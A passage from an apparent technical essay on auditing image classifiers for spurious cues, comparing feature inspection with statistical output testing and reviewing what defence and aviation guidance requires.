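A search can also stop too early. Li and colleagues built five models that relied on either of two cues, such as a bench detector that favours wooden benches and benches on beaches. Their agent found both cues in only one of the five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. It found both in four of five models that needed the two cues together. These samples are small, but the result is worrying because an auditor needs to catch networks that have learned several substitutes for the object.

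Contributions in the penultimate layer add up, so an auditor can calculate exactly how much the uninspected components contribute to each prediction. If removing them changes no prediction in a test set, no overlooked component was decisive for those pictures. An overlooked component could still be decisive for other pictures, and the auditor may have misread the components they did inspect.

For earlier layers, Chen and colleagues measure how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for:

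faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with no features) / (score with all features − score with no features)

Suppose the class score is 10 with all features, 2 with none and 8 with only the circuit. The faithfulness is then (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. If the score is 4 with the circuit removed, a quarter of the behaviour survives without it. From these figures, the auditor learns how much influence remains unexplained on the pictures tested, but not how many cues it comes from.

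Two independent audits allow a rough estimate of how many ImageNet classes have spurious features. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking one catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Singla and colleagues listed 357 classes with spurious features. Of the 100 classes in Neuhaus and colleagues' test set, 54 were on that list. If the list included 54% of all affected classes, the total would be 357/0.54, or about 660 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

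This calculation assumes that the two searches were independent and that every affected class was equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Obvious cues tend to end up on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The two groups also used different definitions, and any mistaken entries on the longer list would push the estimate up. The estimate is not an upper limit, but it suggests that many affected classes could be missing from both lists.

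### Inspection and statistical testing

Statistical testing can bound a model's failure rate without any knowledge of its features. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can conclude that the rate is below about 0.1%.

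The conclusion holds only for conditions like those sampled. Suppose a hummingbird detector always fails on empty feeders, which make up 1 in 100,000 of the sampled scenes. A test of 3,000 trials would have only a 3% chance of including one. If the detector is then used in a park where 1 scene in 100 shows an empty feeder, it will fail at least 1% of the time, ten times the rate the test seemed to rule out. The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames of one vehicle show almost the same scene, so they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

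Neuhaus and colleagues argue that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict how a deployed model will behave. Dreyer and colleagues compare neural networks with aeroplanes, whose engineers know what each part does, and say that relying only on a model's outputs is often unacceptable in medicine or autonomous driving. On this view, an auditor should check a model's parts as well as its overall performance.

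There are good reasons to doubt that inspection can play that role yet. Learned features have no specification to be tested against, as an aircraft wing does, and their labels are often inaccurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that sparse autoencoders can produce features that look convincing, and that researchers still have to show that these features affect the model's behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods identified spurious correlations about as well as sparse autoencoders did. Li and colleagues also showed with their agent that an auditor can form and test hypotheses about cues using only the model's outputs.

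Inspecting a model doesn't measure how often it fails, so it can't replace testing. It is most useful for suggesting conditions that an ordinary test sample would rarely include. If an auditor finds that a detector uses crosswalks as a cue for pedestrians, a tester can collect 300 independent scenes of pedestrians away from crosswalks. If the detector finds every pedestrian, its miss rate in such scenes is below about 1% at 95% confidence. This result is valid even if the auditor misread the feature, because it depends only on the detector's outputs. A wrong hypothesis may lead the tester to collect 300 scenes unnecessarily, but overlooking a cue is a more serious error because the cue may then go untested.

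It is still uncertain how often inspection would suggest test conditions that an output-only search would miss. A fair comparison would give both kinds of auditor the same models and equal time, then count the failures each auditor's tests revealed.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance puts more weight on testing and documentation than on learned features. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires rigorous verification and realistic testing. If a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies, call for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An auditor could cite these provisions to request access to training data, but none of them requires anyone to inspect the network's features.

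The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under the guidance, applicants should show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. The guidance also distinguishes the explanations that developers, authorities and accident investigators need from those that users need during operation. Applicants choose and document their own methods of explanation, so they could include a feature-level audit in their evidence but do not have to.

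Dreyer and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as a further reason to make models open to inspection. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and leaves aviation mostly to the sector's own rules. The armed force that buys a military target recogniser therefore largely decides whether to inspect its learned features, and could make access to the weights and training data a condition of the contract.
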